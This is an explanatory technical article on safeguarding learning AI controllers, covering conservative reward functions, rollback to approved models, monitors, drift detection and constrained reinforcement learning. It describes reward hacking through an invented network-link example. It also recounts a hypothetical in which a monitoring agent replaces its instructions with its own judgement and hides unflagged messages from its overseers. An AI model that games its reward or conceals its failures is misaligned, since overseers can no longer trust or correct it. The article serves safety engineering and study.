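# Switching a learning AI controller to a more conservative reward, or back to approved models, after a problem is detected

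## What the two interventions are and where they come from

An AI controller is a learning system that chooses actions for the equipment or service it runs, such as how to route traffic through a telephone network or how fast to spin a data centre's fans. Some AI controllers keep learning from the results of their actions while in service, so their behaviour may come to differ from what engineers tested. To reduce that risk and still benefit from the learning, an operator can add a safeguard, a separate component that watches the AI controller and can restrict its actions, its learning or its models.

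The simplest safeguards allow or block individual actions. Two other interventions change the AI controller itself. The controller learns to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. The first intervention replaces this function with a conservative reward, which gives more weight to avoiding harm, instability or unfamiliar behaviour. The second restricts the controller to models that engineers tested and approved before any problem arose. A patent belonging to the network-equipment company Ciena describes each intervention in a line or two.

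### How a controller learns while it runs

Controllers of this kind use reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes it as learning how to match situations to actions to maximise a numerical reward. The learner is not told which actions are right and has to find them by trying actions and recording what follows. One of the book's examples is a controller that adjusts an oil refinery in real time, trading yield against cost and quality, without keeping strictly to the settings that engineers first suggested.

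At each step the controller reads the *state*, which is the information it has about its surroundings. Its *policy*, a rule that is usually a neural network, picks an *action*. The equipment carries out the action, and the reward function turns the result into a single number, the *reward*. If the reward is low, the learning process may change the policy so that it picks a different action the next time that state occurs. Many controllers also store states, actions and rewards in a memory called a replay buffer and keep learning from them.

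A reward covers one step only, and an action can pay well now and cause trouble an hour later. Most methods therefore estimate a *value function* as well: the total reward to expect from a given state onwards if the controller keeps to its present policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as an expected sum:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the action the policy picks there, R is the reward function, and E is the average over random outcomes. For a controller that runs indefinitely, engineers commonly shrink later rewards by a constant factor at each step, which keeps the sum finite. The best policy is the one with the highest value. Because R appears in every term of the sum, changing the reward function also makes the controller's existing value estimates outdated.

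To learn what an action is worth, the controller has to try it, which means forgoing the action that looks best so far. Sutton and Barto call this the exploration-exploitation dilemma and note that decades of mathematical work have not resolved it. Bad trials do no harm in a simulator, but they affect real customers once the controller is in service.

A controller makes decisions using a trained model, called the *inference model*, which is distinct from the process that trains it. Engineers can freeze an inference model so that it keeps running but stops learning. They can also save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at one moment, which may include its learning state, such as the value estimates and the replay buffer. Restoring an earlier copy is called a *rollback*.

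### An invented example: how hard to load a link

Suppose an AI controller chooses each minute among three levels of load for one link in a network. A heavier load carries more traffic, which earns more points, but makes an overload more likely. The operator's lost service and repairs after an overload should count as a loss of 2,000 points, but the engineers who wrote the reward function underestimated this and set the penalty at 500.

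| Loading | Points per minute | Chance of overload | Average score under the reward | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 95 | 0.01 | 90 | 75 |
| Normal | 85 | 0.001 | 84.5 | 83 |
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. Over 1,000 minutes of aggressive loading, the controller earns 95,000 points and has about ten overloads. The reward function deducts 5,000 points for these overloads, which leaves an average of 90 points per minute, but the true deduction is 20,000, which leaves 75. For simplicity, one minute's choice has no effect on the next, so an option's value is its average score per minute.

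The controller enters service with normal loading, which is the right choice, and occasionally tries the alternatives. Its early trials of aggressive loading will probably make that option look better than it is, because there is better than one chance in three that the first 100 minutes of it pass without an overload, giving an estimate of 95. With more experience, the estimate settles at about 90. That is still above 84.5, so the controller switches to aggressive loading and stays there.

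In a day of 1,440 minutes, the move adds an average of 7,920 points to the controller's score but reduces the true value to the operator by 11,520 points. The operator now has about fourteen overloads a day instead of one or two. An engineer watching only the score would think the controller had improved. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the controller earns high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. The learning process has not malfunctioned and the data are accurate, but the formula that scores the data is wrong, so more data will not fix the problem.

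### Simplex, the older design

Engineers were protecting plants from untrustworthy control software well before that software could learn during operation. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described a design called Simplex, which lets a plant switch to new software while running, keeps a trusted unit ready to hold the plant in a safe condition, and returns to the old software if the switch fails. They demonstrated it on a computer balancing an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the program. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two runs the system. According to Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components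 with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor should reject any command that might lead to instability and let the rest through, even if nobody can tell whether they are correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can keep stable. Simplex has no way to correct the advanced controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that the traditional design treats that controller as a black box and leaves the baseline in charge permanently after a switch, and their own version adds retraining.

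### The Ciena patent

*Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control* (Ong, Côté and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a separate, simpler guardian to telecommunications networks and extends it to the learning process. The European Patent Office granted this patent, EP 3 903 453 B1, on 3 April 2024. Its priority dates are in February and August 2019. Ong and colleagues call the AI controller the "AI system" and use "controller" for the part that carries out actions in the network, which is called the network controller below.

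The AI system they describe trains first on a large data set and then keeps refining its behaviour in the live network, sometimes by experiment. They worry about rare, large errors. Their example is a neural network that estimates a property of optical fibre to within 0.2 decibels more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but in a few cases its error is seemingly unlimited. They also doubt the usual remedies. A reward function discourages bad actions only as well as it scores past outcomes, and it may lose its influence as the system discovers new actions. Several AI systems checking one another can all agree on a bad action. A trial on a small network doesn't show what the system will later learn on a large one.

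They propose a safeguard module between the AI system and the network controller, so that every requested action passes through it. The module collects its own telemetry and alarms, independently of the AI system, and applies fixed rules and thresholds to them. One of its tests compares two estimates of the same quantity. Suppose the AI system estimates a measurement at 12 decibels, give or take 0.1, and a cruder method based on engineers' knowledge estimates it at 15, give or take 4. The ranges overlap, so the safeguard accepts 12. If the AI system had estimated 4, the ranges would not have overlapped, and the safeguard would have accepted neither estimate. The module does not try to find the best setting for the network, so it can be much simpler than the system it guards.

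All of that concerns single actions. In paragraph 102 Ong and colleagues go further and list ways in which the safeguard may affect the AI system's future behaviour:

- force it to stop acting, possibly with a deterministic algorithm in its place;
- roll it back to an earlier state;
- change its choice of learning model, for example by "using a more stability-oriented or conservative reward function";
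- revert it to "a pre-defined set of inference models", pruned as needed from its learning model.

The patent gives little guidance for building either intervention. It contains no formula for a conservative reward and no rule for when to restore the original reward. The word "pruned" could mean that engineers fix the set of models in advance or that the safeguard removes models as evidence against them comes in. Elsewhere, Ong and colleagues mention quarantining models that cause trouble, returning to earlier stable models and their weights, and letting AI systems in neighbouring parts of a network exchange lists of valid models, but they give no procedure for these measures.

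The claims, which set the legal limits of what a patent protects, are narrower still. All fifteen concern a safeguard that allows, blocks or modifies actions. Claims 4 and 12 come closest to learning, because they include feeding a human operator's input on an action back to the machine-learning algorithms. Paragraph 102 makes sensible proposals, but Ong and colleagues report no experiment on changing the reward or reverting to earlier models, so evidence on whether the proposals work has to come from elsewhere.

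Ong and colleagues acknowledge that safeguarding in general may keep the network from the best performance the AI system could have reached, and that it will sometimes block an action that should have gone through. They expect operators to accept a less efficient network in exchange for a lower risk of major failure.

A second difficulty is that the safeguard can alter the AI system's state and reward function only "if supported by the AI system". Changing a reward function requires an interface to the learning process, which someone has to build for each AI system and keep secure. If an operator buys a sealed product, it may have no such interface. The safeguard is advertised as working with many different AI systems and needing no change when the operator replaces or upgrades one. That is true for blocking actions, which requires only a place on the path to the network controller, but not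 for changing reward functions.

### Limits on actions and limits on learning

Blocking or modifying a learned controller's actions, or switching to another controller, does not change the learned controller's aim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes behaviour and a monitor decides whether it may affect the physical system. The paper distinguishes shielding, which restricts or alters individual actions, from switching, which hands control to a verified safe controller.

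Shielding, a method described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, can offer proofs of safety. Engineers mark the unsafe states in a simplified model of the environment, then work backwards to find every state from which an unsafe one could become unavoidable. The shield permits only actions that avoid all of these states. In one of the article's demonstrations, a simulated drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded learner never broke the safety rule and mastered the task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded learner took to reach a similar reward. A further test added wind that could push the drone off course. Shields that tolerated a risk of 3 or 5 per cent led to faster learning and higher reward than either no shield or a shield that tolerated no risk, which sent the drone the long way round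 a building. So a limit on actions need not slow learning, though an overly strict one reduces performance. The proofs also depend on the model, so the shield gives no protection in a dangerous state that the model marks as harmless.

On the invented link, the true value returns to 83 points a minute as soon as a safeguard replaces aggressive loading with normal loading. The controller still gives aggressive loading the higher estimate, 90 against 84.5, so it keeps proposing aggressive loading. The operator is safe as long as the safeguard works and nobody turns it off.

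Substitution can also corrupt what the controller learns. Suppose the learning process credits each reward to the action the controller proposed. The estimate for aggressive loading then falls from 90 towards 84.5, the score for normal loading, because the link received normal loading. Eventually the controller cannot tell the two apart, and its estimate for aggressive loading is wrong. The remedy in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is to credit the reward to the action the shield chose.

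A conservative reward addresses the cause of the problem. If the safeguard raises the penalty for an overload from 500 to 2,000, the average scores become 75, 83 and 70, and a controller that learns from them will settle on normal loading even with no block in place. Finding the right penalty is harder when nobody knows how much harm an overload really does. The new reward also doesn't change the controller's policy immediately, so overloads may continue at the old rate until it has learned from the new reward.

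Reverting to an approved model is quicker, because a model that engineers approved for normal loading will load the link normally from its first minute. But reverting leaves the reward function unchanged. If the restored model resumes learning while the penalty for an overload is still only 500 points, it will relearn aggressive loading the same way as before. Engineers can prevent that by freezing the model, but it then loses the ability to adapt that made a learning controller attractive, and it fits less and less well as traffic changes. On this link, the safeguard would have to stop aggressive loading first, by a block or a reversion, and correct the overload penalty before it let the controller learn again.

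## Detecting a problem and choosing the response

So far the invented link has had a known fault, an overload penalty of 500 points that should have been 2,000. A real safeguard has to infer from measurements that something is wrong. The safeguard or an engineer then has to identify the fault, because a new reward function and an older model fix different faults. The *trigger* is the measured condition that makes the safeguard intervene.

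### What a safeguard can measure

A safeguard can check the readings that go into the controller, the decisions that come out, or what happens afterwards. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups its checks this way. The paper is written for developers of operating-system kernels, the core software that allocates a computer's processor, memory and storage. Many of these developers are reluctant to put neural networks in the kernel. The paper proposes *guardrails*, each of which pairs a property that should hold with an action to take when it doesn't.

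The model's input readings should resemble the ones it trained on, and a small change in them should not cause a large change in its decision. Every decision should also be legal. For example, a model must not allocate more memory than the machine has. The model's decisions should beat a crude alternative, such as choosing at random, by enough to outweigh the overhead of running the model. System-wide goals such as fairness between programs should also hold.

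Input and output checks can act before any harm occurs, but they would miss the fault on the invented link because the traffic is familiar and aggressive loading is a legal setting. Only a check on results can catch this fault, and only if it measures the right thing. Saxena and colleagues suggest that software could often extract the performance measure from the reward function. On the link, that measure rises from 84.5 to 90 as the controller goes wrong, so a guardrail using it would never act. A trigger for reward hacking has to use a measure of harm that does not come from the reward function, such as a count of overloads.

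When a property fails, their guardrails can take four actions:

- REPORT logs the violation and its circumstances, which suits early warnings such as slowly drifting inputs.
- REPLACE swaps the learned policy for a known-safe fallback.
- RETRAIN starts training on newer data, away from the live system. It needs protection against malicious programs that provoke it over and over.
- DEPRIORITIZE lowers the priority of other tasks or kills them to free resources, for cases where no fallback will do.

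REPLACE is close to reverting to an approved model. None of the four responses changes the reward function, and RETRAIN on the link would produce a new model with the same bad behavior.

Their worked example is LinnOS, a storage system with a model that predicts whether a drive will answer a request slowly. If the model predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another copy of the data. A wrong prediction can leave a request with a slow drive, which they call a false submit. The guardrail checks the false-submit rate once a second and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5 per cent. In their test, the average response time then fell below that of LinnOS without the guardrail. They show this in a single graph and give no summary figure. The rule they print has no step that turns the model back on.

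### Separate checks for separate faults

Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) built SOL, a framework for programs that use machine learning to manage servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. SOL runs learning and control in separate loops, so the control loop can still take a safe action when the model is late or unreliable. Developers must write separate checks on the data, the model and the end results, while SOL detects late predictions itself.

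One of Wang and colleagues' test programs sets a customer's processor cores to 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz every second. Higher speeds help some workloads but only waste power on others. The researchers injected faults on a single server and compared the outcome with and without the relevant check.

| Injected fault | Check | Effect without the check | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are impossible values | Discard readings outside the valid range | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
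| Broken model always picks the top speed | Compare recent rewards with those expected at normal speed | Power use rises 268% | Rises 18% |
| Predictions arrive 30 seconds late | Return to normal speed after 5 seconds | Power use rises 36% | Rises 3% |

The figures for the broken model come from a disk-bound workload, which gains nothing from a faster processor. The same model did well on a workload that always benefits from extra speed, so checking results alone would not have revealed the problem until the workload changed.

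Checks on end results also tend to catch problems late. Another of Wang and colleagues' programs moves little-used data to slower memory and tries to keep at least 80 per cent of accesses in the fast memory. On a workload they designed to be hard to learn, the program met this target 66 per cent of the time with no safeguards and 90 per cent with all of them. In one episode, the check on results took several minutes to restore the target, whereas adding the check on the model prevented the violation.

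While a model fails its check, SOL substitutes default decisions but lets the model keep learning so that it can recover. This works when the fault is in the model rather than the reward. The speed controller's model check only compares rewards with other rewards, so it would pass a controller that was earning high reward in a harmful way. Saxena and colleagues criticize SOL for other reasons. It ties each check to one program, so it cannot express a property that several learned programs affect together, and it requires developers to write a lot of code.

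### Unfamiliar conditions

A safeguard can also intervene when the controller's decisions look uncertain. There are several ways to measure uncertainty, and Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the choice matters a great deal. They used Pensieve, a learned controller that picks the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video. Their safeguard switched to a simple rule, based on how much video the viewer's device had already stored, whenever one of these signals persisted:

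- recent network speeds looked unlike those in the training data;
- five controllers, trained identically except for their random starting points, disagreed about what to do;
- five value functions, trained for a single controller, disagreed about how much reward to expect.

To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks. They then tested them on 30 pairings of training and test data from different sources, some real mobile networks and some synthetic. Unprotected Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule, and sometimes worse than picking the quality at random. All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results, but disagreement among controllers helped least and left the average below that of random choice. Using unfamiliar network speeds as the signal gave the best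 average and the best worst case, while disagreement among value functions gave the highest peak.

Their explanation is that the controllers disagree even on familiar networks, because several different policies can all be good. Matching the other signals' performance on those networks requires a higher threshold, which makes the safeguard miss real problems. The best signal was also the fastest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra controller and four for each extra value function.

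All three protected versions did worse than Pensieve alone on familiar networks. Pensieve learned only before deployment. For a controller that learns in service, the range of familiar conditions keeps growing, and engineers would have to decide which data the detector treats as normal. If the detector learns from everything the controller meets, it may never flag conditions that worsen slowly.

### Changing workloads

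*Drift* is a lasting change in the conditions the controller faces, as opposed to a single odd reading. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) tested drift detectors on recorded traffic from a large web company. Their simulated controller decides how long to wait for a slow server before sending the same request to a second one. Waiting too long delays customers, but resending too soon floods the servers with duplicates. The best setting depends on the traffic, so they trained a separate policy for each traffic pattern and used a detector to choose among them.

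They compared this with a general-purpose detector, which learns to predict how the system will evolve and declares a change when its predictions fail. With default settings, the detector launched hundreds of models. After tuning, it still could not separate the patterns. One recording changed too smoothly, and the other changed too often for the detector, which assumes that each pattern lasts a minimum time. Both recordings were also so noisy that predictions often failed even when the pattern had not changed.

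Their own detector uses knowledge of the problem to group traffic into two or three patterns, based only on how fast requests arrive and how much work each one needs. On the smoothly changing recording, the complete system improved on a single continually trained policy by 22 per cent on average and by a factor of two at best. In simpler tests, it tolerated a detector that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. The comparison favours their design somewhat, because they fitted the detector to the recording and because the general-purpose version also used a different learning algorithm. Still, an operator who plans to keep one approved model per traffic pattern should not expect an off-the-shelf detector to choose the right one reliably.

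Their safeguard against immediate harm was much simpler. It took over and stopped all duplicate requests when any server's queue exceeded 50, and handed back control once every queue fell below 3.

### How long detection takes

Every trigger needs a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the safeguard keeps replacing a controller that is working well, and if it is too high, the safeguard leaves a faulty one running. For rare events such as overloads, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test lets an engineer calculate this trade-off.

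The test compares two possible overload rates. On the invented link, these are 0.001 a minute under normal loading and 0.01 under aggressive loading. Each minute contributes a score x, the logarithm of how much likelier that minute's outcome is at the faulty rate:

- after an overload, x = ln(0.01 / 0.001) = +2.303;
- after a minute without one, x = ln(0.99 / 0.999) = −0.00905.

The safeguard keeps a running total S, which it never lets fall below zero, and raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold h:

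S ← max(0, S + x)

Without the floor at zero, months of healthy operation would build up a large negative total, which a new fault would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

Under the fault, the total grows by an average of 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141 a minute, so detection takes about h / 0.0141 minutes. The average time between false alarms is at least e^h minutes. The operator loses 8 points for each minute of undetected aggressive loading, because the true value is 75 instead of 83.

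| Threshold h | Average detection time | Cost of the delay | Guaranteed average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 1,000 = 6.9 | 491 minutes (about 8 hours) | 3,900 points | 1,000 minutes (17 hours) |
| ln 100,000 = 11.5 | 818 minutes (about 14 hours) | 6,500 points | 100,000 minutes (69 days) |

The higher threshold improves the guarantee a hundredfold but adds five and a half hours of delay. The guarantee is only a minimum, and on this link a very cautious one. At the lower threshold, a false alarm typically requires four overloads within about four hours. If overloads occur independently at the healthy rate, the average wait for a false alarm is roughly 330,000 minutes, or 230 days. But real overloads tend to cluster, for instance when a neighbouring link fails, and this is the main reason to prefer the higher threshold.

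After a false alarm, the operator loses no points if the safeguard imposes normal loading on a controller that was already using it. If the safeguard imposes cautious loading instead, the operator loses 13 points a minute, and over five hours that equals the loss from the eight-hour detection delay.

Detection is slow because the faulty link produces only about five overloads in those eight hours. Monitoring a more frequent warning sign, such as a nearly full queue, would speed up detection. The safeguard could also react to the switch to aggressive loading, which is visible within a minute. But the operator bought a learning controller so that it would change its behaviour, and an alarm at every change would defeat that purpose.

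### Looking for failures in advance

Engineers can also search for conditions in which a controller performs badly before the live system encounters them. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki describe REGUARD, a system that does this and then corrects the controller without retraining it. A search program generates network conditions and looks for those with the largest *regret*, the gap between the controller's performance and that of the best available reference method under the same conditions. Regret is low when every method performs badly, so the search concentrates on avoidable failures.

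REGUARD then compares the two sets of decisions step by step and learns simple rules for recognising risky states. A rule can make the controller's decision more or less aggressive, but only by a small, bounded amount. When no rule applies, the controller's decision stands. The rules are readable enough to explain a failure. For example, Park, a learned controller that assigns jobs to servers, sent small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. The rules make the fast servers available again in those states.

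Hè and colleagues tested the controllers Park, Pensieve and Sage. Their search found conditions in which these controllers performed 43 to 64 per cent worse than the reference. In one of these conditions, Sage, a learned controller that decides how fast to send data over a network, had 94 per cent lower throughput than BBR, a conventional method. The paper reports that these gaps shrank by 79 to 85 per cent, but the reductions calculated from its detailed results are 85 per cent for Pensieve, 80 per cent for Sage and 73 per cent for Park.

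Retraining on the difficult conditions often worsened performance in other conditions. On ordinary traffic, it raised Sage's performance gap from 0.009 to between 0.078 and 0.148, depending on the method, whereas the rules lowered it slightly, to 0.006. Retraining beat the rules in a few milder tests. Evaluating the rules also takes time, which increases Sage's use of the 10 milliseconds it has for each decision from 41 per cent to about half.

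For a controller that learns in service, the main limitation is that the rules describe the weaknesses of one fixed policy, so engineers would have to repeat the search as the policy changed. REGUARD also measures regret with a reward function. On the invented link, the faulty reward scores aggressive loading above the alternatives, so the search would find no regret in it.

### From diagnosis to response

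An alarm shows that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause.

| Fault | Typical signs | Response that fits | Response that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mispriced reward | The score holds or rises while an independent count of harm gets worse | Block the harmful action, correct the reward, then resume learning | Restore an earlier model and keep the reward |
| Damaged or badly updated model | Score and results both fall soon after an update, on familiar inputs | Restore an approved model | Change the reward and wait for the model to learn from it |
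| Changed environment | Unfamiliar inputs; older models do badly too | Use a fallback policy or a model approved for the new conditions, then retrain | Restore the model that suited the old conditions |
| Corrupted data | Impossible or missing values in the records | Stop learning, discard the bad records, restore a checkpoint from before they arrived | Restore the model but keep learning from the bad records |
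| Faulty sensor | One instrument disagrees with independent ones | Ignore the sensor, use a fallback that does not need it, repair it | Retrain, or switch to another model that reads the same sensor |

Several of these faults would set off the same CUSUM alarm on the invented link, because the test counts only recorded overloads. The most obvious cause is that the controller may have switched to aggressive loading. Hot weather might also have raised the chance of an overload under normal loading from 0.001 to 0.01. Or the overload counter might be faulty and wrongly record about one busy minute in a hundred as an overload.

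Engineers can separate these cases with the log of the controller's actions and a second overload count from independent equipment. If the counts disagree, they should suspect the counter. If the counts agree and the log shows normal loading, the environment has changed. If the log shows aggressive loading, they can apply the reward function to the recorded results. If it scores aggressive loading above normal loading, the reward function is at fault. If it scores normal loading higher, this suggests the model is damaged. While they investigate, the safeguard can hold the link at cautious loading, which loses at most 13 points a minute, or 780 an hour.

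Suppose they skip the diagnosis and always restore the approved model, which uses normal loading. If the reward is at fault, the overloads stop only until the model relearns aggressive loading. It then loads aggressively for another eight hours before the alarm sounds. Each round loses about 3,900 points and causes five overloads, and the procedure has no step that ends the cycle.

The same habit fails in hot weather, when normal loading is worth 85 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 65 points a minute and cautious loading is worth 70. The restored model keeps the link on normal loading, which loses 7,200 points a day compared with cautious loading, and continues to overload the link at ten times the old rate.

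Always raising the penalty is no better. With the faulty counter and a penalty of 2,000, normal loading also appears to be worth 65 points, so the controller learns to load the link cautiously. The operator loses 13 points a minute, or 18,720 a day, even though most of the recorded overloads never happened. A damaged model may not respond to a new reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the broken model picked the top speed whatever happened, and the remedy was to stop using its decisions.

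### When the safeguard's picture is incomplete

Even a careful diagnosis depends on what the safeguard and its engineers can observe. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries to AI. The method treats an overseer's correction as itself a possible source of danger. The overseer may fail to correct the system when needed, correct it unnecessarily, act at the wrong time, or keep the correction in place for too long or too short a time. Each mistake can happen even when every component works as designed, if the overseer misunderstands the system. For example, the overseer may be mistaken about what the reward function actually rewards, or unaware that the environment has changed.

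In their hypothetical example, an AI agent monitors chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags possible bomb plots. The agent discovers patterns that predict a plot better than the list of suspicious terms its overseers supplied, and starts to rely on those patterns instead. The overseers check a sample, find unflagged conversations that contain listed terms, and force the agent back to the list. It then misses plots that it would have caught using the patterns.

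Barrett and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often such corrections backfire. It also doesn't imply that overseers should defer to a system that departs from its instructions. In another of their scenarios, the agent decides that one group is harmless and hides its failure to flag that group's messages. Overseers who saw only a small sample of unflagged conversations could not tell the two cases apart.

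A similar mistake is possible on the invented link. Suppose a neighbouring link is failing, and the controller loads the invented link aggressively to relieve it. Overloads on the invented link rise and trigger the alarm, so the safeguard restores normal loading. The excess traffic then returns to the failing neighbour, where the safeguard does not count overloads. The safeguard records fewer overloads, even though the network as a whole is worse off.

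The safeguard should measure harm across everything its correction can affect, and engineers should be ready to withdraw a correction that does not reduce the total. After a successful correction, evidence that the overload rate has returned to 0.001 builds up at only 0.0067 a minute, less than half as fast as evidence of the fault, because a minute without an overload is only weak evidence of a repair. Confirming the repair to the standard of the lower threshold takes about 17 hours, twice as long as detecting the fault.

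## Writing a more conservative reward function

Once the diagnosis points to a reward that weighs outcomes wrongly, engineers have to write a better formula, and their options depend on what they know. If they know which outcome does harm and roughly how serious it is, they can subtract a proportionate penalty from the reward whenever it occurs. If they know only how much harm is tolerable, they can set a limit. If they cannot say what is wrong with the reward, they can still penalise the controller for straying from behaviour they trust. Any of these formulas can be too strict and produce a controller that avoids harm by doing little useful work.

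### A fixed penalty on harm

The simplest conservative reward subtracts a charge:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − p · C(s, a)

Here C counts the harm and p is the penalty for each unit of it. On the hypothetical link, R is the points earned for carrying traffic, and C is 1 in a minute with an overload and 0 otherwise. The formula protects against a harm that engineers have already identified. To use it, they need a reliable count of that harm and a penalty for it.

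The right penalty, p, equals the true loss of 2,000 points, but suppose nobody knows that figure. Aggressive loading scores 95 − 0.01p a minute, normal loading 85 − 0.001p, and cautious loading 70. Normal loading beats aggressive loading when p is above about 1,111 points, and it beats cautious loading when p is below 15,000.

| Overload penalty | Loading the controller learns | True average value per minute |
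|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,111 | Aggressive | 75 |
| About 1,111 to 15,000 | Normal | 83 |
| Above 15,000 | Cautious | 70 |

An engineer can overestimate the true cost sevenfold and still get normal loading, but an estimate of half the true cost leaves the controller aggressive. This favors erring high, up to a point. Above 15,000, the operator loses an average of 7,200 points a day compared with leaving the faulty controller alone.

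An operator may still prefer cautious loading, because the figure of 2,000 is an average and may omit something rare. Suppose one overload in a hundred cuts off a hospital's emergency line, a loss of 1.5 million points. The average loss per overload is then 16,980, and cautious loading is the best choice. Under normal loading, such an accident would happen about once in 69 days, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the first month's records contain none. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has the same effect. If the operator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an overload loses 150,000 points, and otherwise trusts the figure of 2,000, the average is 16,800.

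Even within the range, a penalty near the true cost is better than one that only makes the controller choose normal loading today. With a penalty of 10,000, a warm spell that doubled the chance of an overload under normal loading to 0.002 would make the controller switch to cautious loading, although normal loading would still be worth 81. With a penalty of 1,200, the controller would not switch to cautious loading even in the hot weather described earlier, when it should.

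### Why a penalty is weaker than a ban

A controller will accept a penalty whenever the reward that follows is larger. This problem doesn't arise on the invented link, because one minute has no effect on the next. Suppose instead that an overload resets the link and clears a backlog, so that each of the next 60 minutes earns 40 extra points. The controller then loses 2,000 points to the penalty but gains 2,400 afterward, and if it plans ahead it will learn to cause overloads on purpose. Blocking aggressive loading would remove its quickest way to cause an overload, however large the later reward.

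Engineers cannot ensure that a penalty is large enough just by choosing a big number, because reward hacking often involves a source of reward that they did not foresee and so could not compare with the penalty. The controller's estimates can also be wrong. If it has been lucky and never received the penalty in its first 100 minutes of aggressive loading, raising the penalty from 500 to 2,000 has not yet changed its estimate.

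Unlike a penalty, a ban requires engineers to work out beforehand which actions can lead to the unacceptable outcome. Where they can do that, they should block those actions and use the penalty for harms that are worth weighing against service.

### A limit with a price that adjusts itself

An operator may find it easier to state a tolerable rate of harm than a price. The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps reward and harm separate:

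maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward under policy π, J_C is the expected total harm, and d is the limit. A common way to solve the problem is to charge a price λ for each unit of harm and keep correcting it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured harm − d))

This penalty weight, called the multiplier, rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

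Suppose the operator of the link allows two overloads per 1,000 minutes, the multiplier starts at 500, and η is 100. Under aggressive loading the multiplier rises by an average of 0.8 a minute, so it passes 1,111 after about 13 hours and eight overloads. If the controller responds at once, it then switches to normal loading. Overloads become rarer than the limit allows, so the multiplier drifts back down and the controller returns to aggressive loading. In the long run it loads aggressively a ninth of the time, which gives a true value of about 82.1 and an average of exactly two overloads per 1,000 minutes, even if the operator meant two as an outer bound. A limit of zero fails in the opposite direction, because the multiplier climbs until the controller loads the link cautiously.

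Using simulated robots crossing a small area with five obstacles, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) showed in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier's starting value strongly affects safety. They compared the multiplier method with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and with their own method, RL-SGF. At each update, RL-SGF estimates how small changes in the policy affect reward and safety, then calculates a step that should keep the next policy within the safety limit. They prove that if the current policy is safe and each update uses enough trial runs, the next policy will also be safe with high probability.

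| Method | Point robot: return | Point robot: safe policies | Wheeled robot: return | Wheeled robot: safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

Returns closer to zero are better, and the percentages cover all policies during training. The wheeled robot usually started from an unsafe policy, so its results also show that CPO and RL-SGF can recover from one. The point robot needed 100 trial runs for each of 1,500 updates, or about 7.65 million steps. A link controller that makes one decision a minute would need more than 14 years to take that many steps, so engineers would have to do most of this learning in a simulator.

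Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, address a different weakness. A penalty based on the harm so far takes no account of harm that the current course will cause later. They train a second value function, called a safety critic, to predict future violations, and multiply each reward by a weight:

w = [bᵈ / (bᵈ − 1)] · [1 − b^(c − d)]

Here c is the number of violations so far plus the number predicted. With the paper's settings, b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is 0.89 when c is 23, zero when c is 25, and −8 when c is 27. The controller therefore learns almost normally until it approaches the limit. Engineers who reuse the formula should make sure rewards are positive, because a negative weight turns a negative reward into a bonus.

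They tested the method on six simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push an object. It kept violations close to the limit of 25 and earned more reward than the two rival methods that also roughly respected the limit. CPO went far over the limit here, although it had been safe almost throughout in Mestres and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a good safety record on one simulated task is weak evidence about another.

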